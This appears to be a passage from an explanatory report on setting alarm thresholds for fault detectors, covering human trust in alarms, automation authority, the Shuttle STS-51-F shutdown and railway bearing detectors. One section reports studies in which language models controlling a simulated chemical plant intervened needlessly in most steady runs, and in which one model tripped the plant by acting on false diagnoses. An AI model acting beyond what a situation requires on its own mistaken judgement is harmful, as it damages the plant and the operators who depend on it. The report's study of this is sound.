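Adding the inspector without changing the threshold achieves less than a third of the possible saving. The lower threshold is better only if the inspector is as careful with the 1,670th machine as with the first. If inspections were expensive, or a long list of alarms made the inspector careless, the best threshold would be higher.

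Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the most that a person and a yes-or-no alert can achieve together. They measured each by sensitivity, the gap between the healthy and faulty averages in standard deviations. If the alert has sensitivity *a* and the person has sensitivity *b*, the best combined sensitivity is roughly

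√(*a*² + *b*² − 0.3*ab*).

A person and an alert that each have a sensitivity of 1 can together reach about 1.3. If the alert's sensitivity is 2, the pair reaches about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. An alert with a sensitivity of 0.5 adds equally little to a person with a sensitivity of 1.

The invented detector has a sensitivity of 3.61. The inspector's rates of 95% and 5% correspond to a sensitivity of 3.29, so the two are well matched. At point A, they jointly perform like a single detector with a sensitivity of about 4.35, close to the formula's limit of 4.5.

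People get this benefit only if they give the alert the right weight. Meyer and Kuchar found that trusting the alert too much moves the pair's performance towards the alert's own, while trusting it too little moves performance towards the unaided person's. Someone who relies heavily on a poor alert can therefore do worse than with no alert, and someone who trusts an excellent one too little can do worse than the alert alone. These losses are much smaller when the person and the alert have similar sensitivities.

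### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on with other work when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make an alarm less informative, and misses should reduce only reliance.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested 32 students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. After practice, each completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure. One group had no detector, one had a perfect detector, and two had detectors that were right in 60% of trials. One of these imperfect detectors made errors that were all false alarms, while the other's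 errors were all misses. The researchers warned both groups which kind of error to expect.

| | No detector | Perfect detector | Detector with false alarms | Detector with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms in the 40 trials with a failure | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Alarms in the 40 trials without one | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Students' sensitivity to failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time, seconds | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |

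Misses reduced students' reliance on the detector's silence but not their compliance with its alarms. Students whose detector missed failures watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures it missed. When the detector did sound, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect detector.

False alarms damaged both. Students whose detector gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first, and they still accepted about a third of the false alarms. They also steered worse than the perfect-detector group while the alarm was silent, even though their detector never missed a failure and they had no reason to look at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated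 UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports a similar effect in an earlier eye-tracking experiment, where frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes to the monitored instruments and away from their other tasks.

### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

Dixon and colleagues concluded that they do. But Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found the opposite with student pilots, who steered while watching a traffic display for aircraft on course to pass too close. Twelve pilots had an alert that made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters. Another twelve had one with a lower threshold, which made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Both were right 75% of the time.

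The pilots with more false alarms did better at both tasks. Their sensitivity to conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the other group, and their steering error was about 11% lower. They responded more slowly in some conditions. This may have made them more accurate, because a conflict becomes clearer as the aircraft get closer. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain. The groups contained different people, so some of the gain may come from differences between the pilots.

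About 70% of the low-threshold alerts in the traffic study were real, compared with 56% of the alarms from Dixon's false-alarm-prone detector. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to much lower thresholds or to rare events, where far fewer than half of the alerts may be real.

Other work finds that people are more sensitive to misses than to false alarms. In the dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) describes a chemical-plant simulation by Gérard and Manzey. When the share of alarms that were real fell from 90% to 70%, participants followed about 25% fewer alarms without checking. Their unchecked trust in silence dropped by the same amount when the share of silences that were correct fell only from 98% to 93%. However, Schuler's analysis of 22 studies found no significant difference between the effects of false alarms and misses.

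Much of the disagreement may depend on whether people can see the faults the detector misses. Dixon's students had the gauge in front of them, so a miss took some of their attention but seldom led to a failure. The fleet's crew cannot watch 1,000 machines, and a fault that raises no alarm stays hidden until the machine breaks. An experiment in which people can easily make up for misses therefore understates the harm misses do in maintenance, though its evidence that false alarms wear down attention still applies.

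### How reliable a detector must be to help

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon reviewed 35 results from experiments that compared people with and without an imperfect detector. They concluded that a detector helps if it is right more than about 70% of the time and makes performance worse if it is right less often. Designers have often repeated the 70% figure.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Their 12 studies gave a crossover of 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. They found no statistically reliable link between the benefit to people and either the detector's false-alarm rate or the share of alarms that were real. The studies may have been too few and too varied to show one.

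The percentage also depends on which decisions one counts. Rein and colleagues asked whether a tool that warns air traffic controllers of future conflicts was good enough to put on the controllers' main display. The tool's percentage was above the range if they counted the many harmless pairs of aircraft for which it gave no warning, and below the range if they left those pairs out.

This problem is extreme in maintenance, where faults are rare. At point A, the hypothetical detector is right on 99% of machine-days, far above any proposed limit, yet fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.99% of machine-days. The 70% rule comes from experiments in which failures were common, often occurring in half of all trials, so it is almost no use for judging a detector of rare faults.

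### Crying wolf

When most alarms are false, people respond slowly or stop responding, an effect that the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz named after the boy who cried wolf. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical-plant control room, where the share of real alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. When few alarms were real and participants could not check them, many participants ignored a large part of them. When they could look up the true state of the plant, they ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. They ignored alarms again when they were given more of their other work to do.

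Across the studies in Schuler's review, for every ten-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were real, people followed about 7 percentage points more alarms without checking and checked about 5 points fewer. When fewer than about 70% of alarms were real, people checked more often than they complied without checking. The figures on checking come from only three publications.

Schuler also sets out when checking pays, if a check always reveals the truth. Write *c* for the cost of a check, *M* for the extra cost of a miss and *K* for the cost of a needless repair. A check is worthwhile when the probability of a fault lies between

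*c* / *M* and 1 − *c* / *K*.

If the probability of a fault is below that range, ignoring the alarm is cheaper, and if it is above, the crew should go straight to the repair. With the fleet's prices of $100, $200,000 and $5,000, the range runs from 0.05% to 98%. Every alarm at point A is therefore worth inspecting, although only about 1 in 110 inspections will find a fault. An inspector who stops checking after a hundred trips without finding one is making an understandable but expensive mistake.

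The lower threshold at point A loses its whole advantage if the inspector dismisses half the alarms without checking them. The crew would then repair about 16 faults a year after 1,800 inspections. An attentive inspector at point B would also catch about 16, with about 50 inspections.

Inspectors may also miss more faults after a long run of sound machines. *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks*, a study of factory quality control, describes a "fault rate effect" in which inspectors find a smaller share of defects at each stage of reinspection. If the fleet's inspector confirmed 80% of real faults rather than 95%, the crew would repair 26 a year instead of 31.

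### Alarms that show how likely a fault is

A yes-or-no alarm loses information because a score just above the threshold produces the same signal as one far above it. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, keeps some of that information by showing several levels of confidence.

The fleet could use both of its thresholds. Scores above 3.72 would raise a high alarm, about one a week, and nearly a third of those would be real. Scores between 2.33 and 3.72 would raise a low alarm, about ten a day, of which roughly 1 in 220 would be real. Each level would catch about half of the real faults detected. The crew could respond immediately to high alarms and inspect the low ones during its rounds. If it ignored the low alarms, the effect would be the same as using only the higher threshold, and the faults behind them would be missed.

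Tests of graded alarms have given mixed results. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz first tried them in 1988 on people who steered while monitoring a numerical display. They reported that graded alarms helped people divide their attention between tasks and did not necessarily add to mental load. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a middle level between "conflict" and silence and found no general benefit. At the higher alert threshold, the pilots steered about 7% worse with three levels than with two.

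Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people to judge whether a speckled image was mostly orange or mostly blue, with help from a detector that was right 93% of the time. Some participants saw only the detector's answer, while others also saw a number that showed how strong the evidence was. The number made no detectable difference. Help from the detector raised sensitivity by 0.48 with the number and 0.55 without it.

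Where the alert levels are set may explain some of the conflict. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, compared four detectors with the same sensitivity in a search for abnormal cells. One classified every case and was right 84% of the time. The other three left borderline cases unclassified and were right on 90%, 94% or 96% of the rest. All four helped people, and the three graded detectors tended to help slightly more.

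Swanson's review of earlier work also found cases where the benefit of graded alarms depended on the type of error. In one, they improved decisions only when the detector was prone to false alarms. Maintenance detectors usually are, but an extra alarm level helps only if the crew responds to it differently.

### Underusing good detectors

People also ignore detectors for reasons other than false alarms. Bartlett and McCarley's participants were right about 84% of the time on their own, and they knew that their detector was right 93% of the time. With its help they reached about 90%, which is less than they would have scored by copying it every time.

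The results came closest to a model in which people settle disagreements at random and defer to the detector 93% of the time. This may be a coincidence, because participants leaned towards the detector's verdicts much less than the model predicts. In a third experiment, participants scored points for correct answers and lost points for wrong ones, but this did not solve the problem. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* adds that people combine their judgement with a detector's less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs.

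*Leaving money on the table* tested 127 people with detectors of different reliability and tasks of different difficulty. Their performance fell furthest short of the best possible when the detector was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when the detector could help most. People did not increase their use of the detector enough as it improved. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes a common explanation, that after an alarm people require less evidence to report a fault, but still more than they should.

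Operators can also depend so much on a system that they fail to react when it does not alert them, as Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) discuss in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* Swanson describes an experiment in which people who had worked with a perfect system stopped looking at other information, while people who had seen the system fail relied on it less completely. A record of few visible errors can therefore encourage careless reliance as well as good compliance.

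Such results raise the question of whether a person should review a very good detector's alarms at all. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations suggest that the person adds little when the detector is far more sensitive than the person, but they assume that the two have independent evidence and that an alarm has no consequences beyond the decision itself.

### Maintenance crews

Most of this evidence comes from students who made dozens of decisions in an hour, often with a real fault in half the cases. A mechanic may have a whole shift to inspect one gearbox, with better instruments than the detector's, but may also wait months between real faults. The experiments therefore show the direction of the effects more reliably than their size.

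Trust remains a practical problem for the industry. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (2026) describes how aircraft maintenance and overhaul companies are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. Their crews also differ from the laboratory participants in that they can ask for the component's history, compare it with its twin on the other engine, or wait for the next flight's data. This matters for the threshold because the checks help only if the crew still thinks the alarm is worth the trouble.

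## When the detector may act by itself

When a detector only advises, a person can stop a false alarm before it leads to more than an unnecessary inspection. If the detector acts directly on the machine, every false alarm triggers that action and its consequences. The right threshold therefore depends on the detector's authority, meaning what it may do without a person's decision.

### Four steps of authority

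Advising and acting lie on a scale. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) lists eight levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that chooses an action and carries it out regardless of what the person wants. Four steps cover most fault detectors.

| Step | What the detector does | Result of a false alarm | Result of a missed fault |
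|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Shows a score or a warning light | Someone looks at a healthy machine | The fault continues until someone finds it another way |
| Recommend | Proposes an action that needs approval | An inspection, and a needless shutdown or repair if the person agrees | The fault continues, and the person has less reason to look for it |
| Act unless vetoed | Starts the action after a set time unless someone cancels it | The action goes ahead unless someone spots the error in time | The fault continues, perhaps with nobody watching |
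| Act at once | Starts the action immediately | The action always goes ahead | The fault continues until another safety system stops the machine or it breaks |

A detector that recommends an action and one that acts unless vetoed give similar results when the operator is alert, but very different results when nobody responds. Suppose the invented fleet's detector operates at point A and each alarm proposes a shutdown. Suppose also that the operator responds in time to half of the alarms and judges 95% of those correctly.

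| | Shutdown needs approval | Shutdown goes ahead unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Faults stopped a year | 16 | 32 |
| Needless shutdowns a year | 91 | about 1,900 |

An inattentive operator causes missed faults under the approval rule and needless shutdowns under the veto rule. The veto rule is better here only if a missed fault does more harm than about 111 needless shutdowns.

Automatic action can also hide a fault from the people who will have to deal with it. Sheridan and Nadler describe a Simmons Airlines ATR-72 that flew into icing near Chicago in 1994. The crew did not know that the autopilot was countering a tendency to turn right. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disconnected, the aircraft rolled sharply, and the surprised crew could not recover. Sheridan and Nadler recommend a return towards manual control when automation cannot handle a situation. This works only if people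 learn of the problem early enough.

### One detector, two prices

In the invented fleet, the choice between points A and B depends on what an alarm triggers. Point A is better once a miss costs more than about 220 false alarms, which is about $44,000 if each false alarm leads to a $200 inspection and about $11 million if each causes a $50,000 shutdown.

The next table assumes that a missed fault costs $500,000. A correct shutdown adds no cost, because the crew has to stop a faulty machine for the repair anyway.

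| Cost a year | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | $1.8 million | $9.9 million |
| False alarms, if each causes an inspection | $0.7 million | $0.007 million |
| False alarms, if each causes a shutdown | $183 million | $1.8 million |
| Total with inspections | $2.6 million | $9.9 million |
| Total with shutdowns | $184 million | $11.7 million |

With no detector, the fleet would lose about $18 million a year to faults. Automatic shutdown at point A would cost ten times as much, but the same alarms would save more than $15 million a year if a person checked them first.

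The expected-cost rule gives a best threshold of 2.19 if alarms lead to inspections and 3.72 (point B) if they lead to shutdowns. The detector catches 92% of faults at the lower threshold and 46% at the higher one, so a supplier's single detection rate can't be correct for both uses.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a test for deciding whether a person or the automation should handle a failure. It uses each one's probabilities of a miss and a false alarm, the losses from wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones, and the base rate of failures. The losses, benefits and base rate are the same whoever decides, so the choice depends on the error rates.

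Write *D*ₘ and *F*ₘ for the machine's detection and false-alarm rates, and *D*ₕ and *F*ₕ for the human's. As before, *p* is the base rate, *K* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. The machine has the lower expected cost when

*pM*(*D*ₘ − *D*ₕ) > (1 − *p*)*K*(*F*ₘ − *F*ₕ).

The left side is the saving from the extra faults the machine catches, and the right side is the cost of its extra false alarms.

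Suppose a crew member who inspects every machine daily catches 60% of faults and needlessly shuts down 0.05% of healthy machines. A needless shutdown costs $50,000, and this time a missed fault costs $5 million.

| | Faults missed a year | Needless shutdowns a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew member | 15 | about 180 | $82 million |
| Detector at threshold 2.33 | 4 | 3,650 | $201 million |
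| Detector at threshold 3.09 | 11 | 365 | $73 million |

The crew member performs better than the detector at point A but worse than it at a threshold of 3.09. A fair comparison has to use the best threshold for the action in question, because one taken from an advisory installation makes the detector look worse than it is.

Some limiting cases need no exact prices:

- If one candidate misses fewer faults and also raises fewer false alarms, it is the better choice at any price.
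- As faults become rarer, the cost of false alarms outweighs everything else, and the candidate with fewer of them wins.
- As a miss becomes more expensive, the candidate with the higher detection rate wins.
- If the person can never respond in time, *D*ₕ and *F*ₕ are both zero. The machine should then act only if its false-alarm rate is below the break-even rate.

The test relies on averages, and a person's error rates are hard to estimate because they change with workload and with how often real faults occur. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value, which matter when one error could ruin the operator. The same method can compare modes of automation, such as the approval and veto rules above.

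### Faults that leave no time to check

Having a person decide offers no advantage if the damage happens before they can respond. A protective relay has to disconnect a short circuit long before anyone could read a message about it, so if the relay only advised an operator, the short circuit would almost never be disconnected in time.

For most faults, which are less extreme, the choice depends on how often people respond in time. At the earlier costs of $500,000 for a miss, $200 for an inspection and $50,000 for a shutdown, advisory alarms at point A would save about $16.4 million a year if people reached every detected fault in time, less $0.7 million for inspections. Automatic shutdown at point B would save $8.3 million a year, or $6.5 million after subtracting the cost of needless shutdowns. The two options are equal if people reach about 44% of the detected faults in time. Below that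 share, automatic shutdown is better, even though it misses more than half of the faults.

When a fault develops too fast for anyone to respond, automatic shutdown is worth having at point B if a missed fault costs more than about $110,000, and at point A only if it costs more than $5.6 million. The speed of the fault is a reason to automate the shutdown, but it does not reduce the cost of false shutdowns.

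### Switching to a backup

An automatic response can switch to a backup instead of stopping the machine, and then the harm from a false alarm depends on how reliable the backup is. *On Threshold Optimization in Fault Tolerant Systems* (Gustafsson, Åslund and colleagues, 2008) analyzes this case. Its example is the Swedish Gripen fighter, which has a main navigation system, an independent backup and a monitor that compares the two.

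The combined system can fail in two ways. The main system may fail without an alarm, or an alarm, right or wrong, may cause a switch to a backup that then fails before anyone can repair it. Write *p*₁ for the probability that the main system fails and *p*₂ for the probability that the backup does. If alarms and backup failures are independent,

P(system failure) = *p*₁(1 − *D*) + *p*₂[*p*₁*D* + (1 − *p*₁)*F*].

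Collecting the terms in *F* and *D* gives

P(system failure) = (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂ × *F* − *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) × *D* + *p*₁.

Gustafsson and colleagues call *D* the detection power. They define the influence ratio as the factor in front of *F* divided by the factor in front of *D*:

influence ratio = (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂ / [*p*₁(1 − *p*₂)], which is roughly *p*₂ / *p*₁ when both are small.

The probability of system failure is lowest where the slope of the ROC curve equals the influence ratio. This is the expected-cost rule with risk in place of money. A false alarm puts the system on a backup that fails with probability *p*₂, so *K* is *p*₂. A miss loses the 1 − *p*₂ chance that the backup would have worked, so *M* is 1 − *p*₂. The rule doesn't require a monetary value for a crash, because both errors lead to the same kind of loss.

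Suppose each machine in the invented fleet has a backup that takes over after an alarm. The main system fails on 1 machine-day in 10,000, as before. Without a detector, the backup never takes over, so the whole system fails at the same rate, or 10 times per 100,000 machine-days.

| Chance that the backup fails before repair | Influence ratio | Best threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate, per machine-day | System failures per 100,000 machine-days |
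|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1.80 | 96% | 3.6% | 0.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 101 | 3.08 | 70% | 0.1% | 4.1 |
| 1 in 2 | 9,999 | 4.36 | 23% | 0.0007% | 9.2 |

If the backup is good, the detector can switch to it on the slightest evidence of a fault and cut failures by a factor of 14. The detector must switch to a poor backup only when a fault is nearly certain, and it then prevents fewer than a tenth of failures.

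Gustafsson and colleagues show that the same form holds for any system that changes its configuration after an alarm. In one example, a sensor fails with probability 0.2, and after an alarm the system replaces its reading with an estimate based on a second sensor. The influence ratio is 4.1. By their formula, the best threshold lowers the probability of system failure from 0.0004 to about 0.0003, while switching every time would raise it to about 0.001.

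Sometimes a detector is unnecessary, however accurate it is. If the backup configuration is more likely to fail than the main one with a known fault, switching makes matters worse even when the alarm is correct, so the system should never switch. If the backup is more reliable than the main configuration without a fault, the system should use the backup all the time.

### A healthy engine shut down in flight

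The Space Shuttle had three main engines, each with a computer that could shut it down. The consequences of a needless shutdown depended on where the Shuttle was, as Challenger's STS-51-F mission showed in July 1985. According to NASA, a coolant valve malfunctioned on July 12 after the engines had started, three seconds before liftoff, and all three shut down. The crew flew 17 days later. *Space Shuttle*, NASA's reference text on the vehicle, describes this kind of shutdown on the pad as fail-safe.

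The shutdown during the flight on July 29 was more dangerous, and the engine was healthy. According to NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), two sensors measured the temperature at a fuel pump in each engine, and the computer enforced a maximum temperature, called a redline.

| Time after launch | Event | Automatic shutdown on the other two engines |
|---|---|---|
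| 3 min 31 s | One of the centre engine's two sensors fails, and its computer rejects the readings | On |
| 5 min 43 s | The other sensor drifts above the redline, and the computer shuts the engine down | Switches off automatically |
| 7 min | Challenger can now reach a runway across the Atlantic on one engine | Crew switches it on, on instructions from the ground |
| 8 min to 8 min 10 s | Challenger passes the point where it could lose another engine and still drop its fuel tank safely | On |
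| 5 seconds later | A sensor fails on a second engine, and the remaining one reads close to the redline | Crew switches it off, on instructions from the ground |
| 9 min 42 s | The two engines cut off, with Challenger 110 feet per second short of its target speed | – |

Challenger reached a lower orbit than planned and made up the missing speed with its smaller engines. NASA said this might not have been possible if the engine had stopped even a few seconds earlier.

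The computer's persistence rule required three readings above the redline, one second apart, and then a logic check. It did not help, because the broken sensor kept reading high, though not high enough for the computer to reject the temperature as impossible. Other measurements pointed to a healthy pump. The pressures were normal, and a valve that would have opened to give an underperforming pump more power had not moved.

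The Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month* reported that the sensors had shown temperatures of about 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit in 1983 test firings, against a safe maximum of 1,300. Three had failed during earlier launches, but never two at once. Investigators found that a very thin platinum wire had snapped in one of the sensors. Two sensors with the same weak part give less protection than two independent ones.

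NASA gave the computer this authority because an overheated pump could make the engine explode faster than a person could react. Switching the limits on and off during the flight follows the influence ratio. After the first shutdown, losing a second engine could have left the crew without a safe way down, so another shutdown needed far stronger evidence. At seven minutes, the Shuttle could land on one engine, so automatic protection was worth having again. When that option ended, the flight needed both remaining engines, and Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for them, called for the limits to be off.

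Howard had only seconds to decide, but the team had practised a very similar failure three days earlier. Tom Holloway, the head of the flight directors' office, said it was very difficult to know whether the last sensor would have shut the engine down. The call may have saved the Shuttle or may have been an unnecessary precaution, but it was right either way, given what a second false shutdown would have done.

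### Giving a monitor authority in stages

Davidson and Stephens report in *Advanced Health Management System for the Space Shuttle Main Engine* that the false shutdown on STS-51-F was the only in-flight engine shutdown in the Shuttle's first 113 missions. The computers' limits covered temperatures and pressures but not pump vibration, because engineers had no reliable way to tell a failed sensor from a failing pump.

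An earlier vibration monitor had worked well in ground tests, where it stopped engines before failures got worse. Then data from flight STS-32R showed noise on several vibration channels. The monitor was not active, but it would have mistaken the noise for a pump failure and shut down a healthy engine. The program suspended the monitor's use in flight indefinitely but had no reason to take it off the test stand, where a needless shutdown only interrupts a test.

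Its replacement separates the vibration at the pump's own rotation speed from the background. It also checks each of the pump's three sensors and ignores any that fail. It can shut the engine down only if at least two sensors remain and all of them agree, whereas the temperature logic on STS-51-F let one remaining sensor stop the engine. Davidson and Stephens calculate that the upgrade would cut the engines' share of the risk during ascent by about 23%.

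The new monitor ran during more than 400 ground tests without a false shutdown. At 95% confidence, that record is still consistent with a false-shutdown rate of up to about 0.7% per engine run, or 2% per flight with three engines.

NASA then extended the system's authority in stages. NASA's *Space Shuttle Main Engine Advanced Health Management System* (2007) confirms that it first flew in December 2006, on one engine of STS-116, where it could only monitor. On STS-117 in June 2007, it had the power to shut down one engine. NASA planned to give it that power on all three engines for STS-118 in August 2007.

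The system analysed the vibration 20 times a second during an ascent of about eight and a half minutes, making roughly 20,000 decisions per engine across its two pumps. If the errors were independent, keeping false shutdowns to one in 1,000 engine flights would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 20 million per decision. One flight without authority to shut down the engine could expose a gross fault in the monitor, but it could not establish a rate that low.

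Davidson and Stephens also describe a planned second phase, in which a separate computer could recommend throttling an engine down or adjusting its fuel mixture. These actions are milder, so a false alarm would do less harm and the computer could respond to weaker evidence. It would also have more time, because it would look for early signs of trouble rather than an imminent failure.

### What advisory use excuses

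A detector that only advises can have a high false alarm rate, as long as someone has the time and the means to check the alarms before deciding whether to act. At point A, the invented fleet spends $0.7 million a year checking false alarms that would cost $183 million if they triggered shutdowns.

Point A stops being the right setting when it produces more alarms than the crew can check. Suppose the crew can inspect two machines a day, but point A produces ten alarms a day. If the alarms all look alike and the crew picks two at random, it inspects a fifth of the real ones and catches about 7 faults a year. With the threshold at about 2.9, the detector would produce two alarms a day. The crew could inspect both and would catch about 28 faults a year.

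The argument is weakest for missed faults. A person can reject a false alarm, but a missed fault gives them no alarm to judge, and people who rely on the detector's silence stop checking for faults themselves.

Sheridan and Nadler describe a study by Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) of air traffic controllers who used an aid that predicted conflicts up to eight minutes ahead. The aid was highly reliable and helped the controllers call out conflicts sooner. In one scenario it gave no warning because it had no information about a pilot's intention to change course, and the controllers noticed the conflict much later or not at all. Those who missed it had looked at the radar less than they did in the same scenario without the aid.

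*Human Factors in Automation Design*, by Lee and Seppelt, describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty lost its GPS signal and its navigation system began to estimate the position from speed and heading. The electronic chart still showed the ship on course. For more than 24 hours the crew followed the chart and disregarded lights on the shore and changes in the colour of the water, until the ship ran aground. Although the system had no authority to steer the ship onto the shoal, it did harm because the crew had stopped checking it against anything else.

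An advisory detector can leave people worse off. Suppose the crew's daily rounds catch 60% of the fleet's faults. Adding the detector at point B raises this to 78%, if the two make independent errors. If the crew then stops doing the rounds, the rate falls to 46%, and the fleet misses 20 faults a year, compared with 15 when it relied on the rounds alone.

The error rates that are acceptable in an advisory detector therefore depend on which other checks continue. An operator may formally drop some of them under a maintenance credit, or people may just stop doing them. Either way, a fault the detector misses matters almost as much as it would if the detector had full authority.

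### Language models in chemical plants

A system that diagnoses a fault correctly may still recommend an unsuitable action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor, but might still propose an action that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow measurement, exceeds the model's authority or comes too late.

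ADMITBench is a framework for judging proposed actions separately from diagnoses. It distinguishes advisory use, supervised use, in which a person approves each action, and constrained autonomous use, in which the model proposes actions within fixed limits. An action has to pass every check on evidence, hazard, authority, procedure and physical consequences. Holding, verifying and escalating to a person all count as valid answers, so a model that is unsure of the fault can still respond correctly. Misra and colleagues have so far built test cases for a reactor and a distillation column. They report no results for any model, so the framework does not show how often correct diagnoses come with wrong actions.

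Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested models with real authority over a simulated plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which Blakely also used. The models could not move valves directly, but they could change targets within limits, switch on ready-made control loops, run approved procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing. Software checked every proposal against fixed limits, and for most changes it also simulated the next six hours.

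Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times with each of four model set-ups: Claude Sonnet 5 at high and low reasoning effort, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each of the 156 runs covered 48 hours of plant time. In 60 runs the plant would have recovered or stayed steady on its own, so the right decision was to leave it alone.

| Controller | Emergency trips | Needless interventions | Average output (cubic metres) |
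|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control only | 15 of 39 runs | 0 of 15 runs | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 of 39 | 0 of 15 | 1,123 |
| Simple rule table | 0 of 39 | 4 of 15 | 961 |
| Four model set-ups together | 3 of 156 | 40 of 60 | 987 to 1,058 |

Under basic control alone, the plant would have tripped in 60 of the 156 runs. The models prevented 59 of those trips but caused two in runs that would otherwise have been safe. Full conventional control prevented all 60 trips, caused none and produced more than the models did. Engineers had tuned that control for this plant, whereas the models worked from a written description of the plant.

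The two extra trips occurred because the model could act on its own false alarms. In one run, the feed composition was varying in a way that basic control could handle, but GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault and took five actions in under six hours. The resulting surges emptied a vessel. In the other run, the same model diagnosed the fault correctly and took the right step, but half an hour later it changed its diagnosis and began correcting a loss of feed that had not happened.

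Of the 40 needless interventions, 39 only disturbed the plant. These were mostly mild and reversible, so they did far less harm than a needless shutdown would. Three of the five scenarios that called for no action contained a real disturbance, so a model could have identified the cause correctly and still been wrong to act.

A controller could also avoid trips while usually getting the diagnosis wrong. The rule table ended with the right diagnosis in only 3 of 39 runs, compared with 26 for Sonnet 5 at high effort, but neither tripped the plant. Avoiding trips is not enough to show good control, however. In a larger test of 64 scenarios, the rule table tripped the plant slightly less often than full conventional control did, but it spent 11 times as many steps outside the operating limits.

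The checking software approved every action that led to a trip, because it checked each one separately and looked only six hours ahead. The trips came from sequences of individually acceptable actions whose effects built up over 10 to 22 hours. The models and the checker were also given the exact plant state and disturbance, which no real plant could provide, so results outside the simulator could well be worse.

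Alhazmi recommends a gate that blocks any intervention while the plant is heading for a safe outcome by itself. The gate would serve the same purpose as a higher alarm threshold and has a similar drawback. In a pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios, a cautious gate cut the share of operating time the model could manage without handing over to an operator from 100% to 41%.

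## Railway bearing detectors: a different action at each threshold

North American freight railways set several thresholds on each detector, and each threshold triggers a different response. A wheel bearing that is a little too warm triggers a message on an office screen, and a very hot one triggers an automatic radio warning to the train's crew. The detector never applies the brakes, so a person has to act at every threshold. On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, 41 minutes after a trackside detector raised a correct but low-priority alert about the bearing that failed.

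### What the detector measures

The roller bearings at the ends of a freight car's axles carry the car's weight while the axles turn. According to the US rail regulator's report on the East Palestine derailment (Federal Railroad Administration, *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ 2023 1813*, 2024), a bearing overheats when its inner parts begin to rub together. The heat degrades the lubricant until the bearing seizes. The end of the axle then overheats and breaks, and the car derails.

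A hot-bearing detector uses infrared sensors on both sides of the track to measure each bearing's temperature as the train passes. Wheel sensors switch it on, and a counter records which axle each reading belongs to. The score is how much hotter the bearing is than the surrounding air, which is about 20 to 25°F (11 to 14°C) for a healthy bearing.

This score can be low on a bearing that is about to fail. Fortune (2024) reported from a hearing of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that heat from a burning bearing can take a while to reach the outside, where a detector can measure it. A safety advisory in the US Federal Register (2023) warns that bearings with fairly large defects can run at normal temperatures for tens of thousands of miles. Other bearings deteriorate so fast that friction weakens the axle within minutes. Crews can't easily see these defects either, because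 bearings are sealed and often show no outward sign of overheating.

### Who hears about each alert

No federal rule specified where railways must place detectors or when the detectors must raise an alarm, so each railway chose its own thresholds. The table shows Norfolk Southern's thresholds at the time of the derailment.

| Reading | Who received the alert | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200°F above the air | Crew by radio, and the monitoring desk | Stop and remove the car from the train |
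| 170 to 200°F above the air | Desk only | Stop and inspect |
| At least 115°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of the axle | Desk only | Stop and inspect |
| Rising over several detectors | Desk only | Contact the crew and inspect, with no time limit |
| Sudden rise at one detector | Desk only | Monitor, contact the crew and email the operations centre, with no time limit and no inspection |

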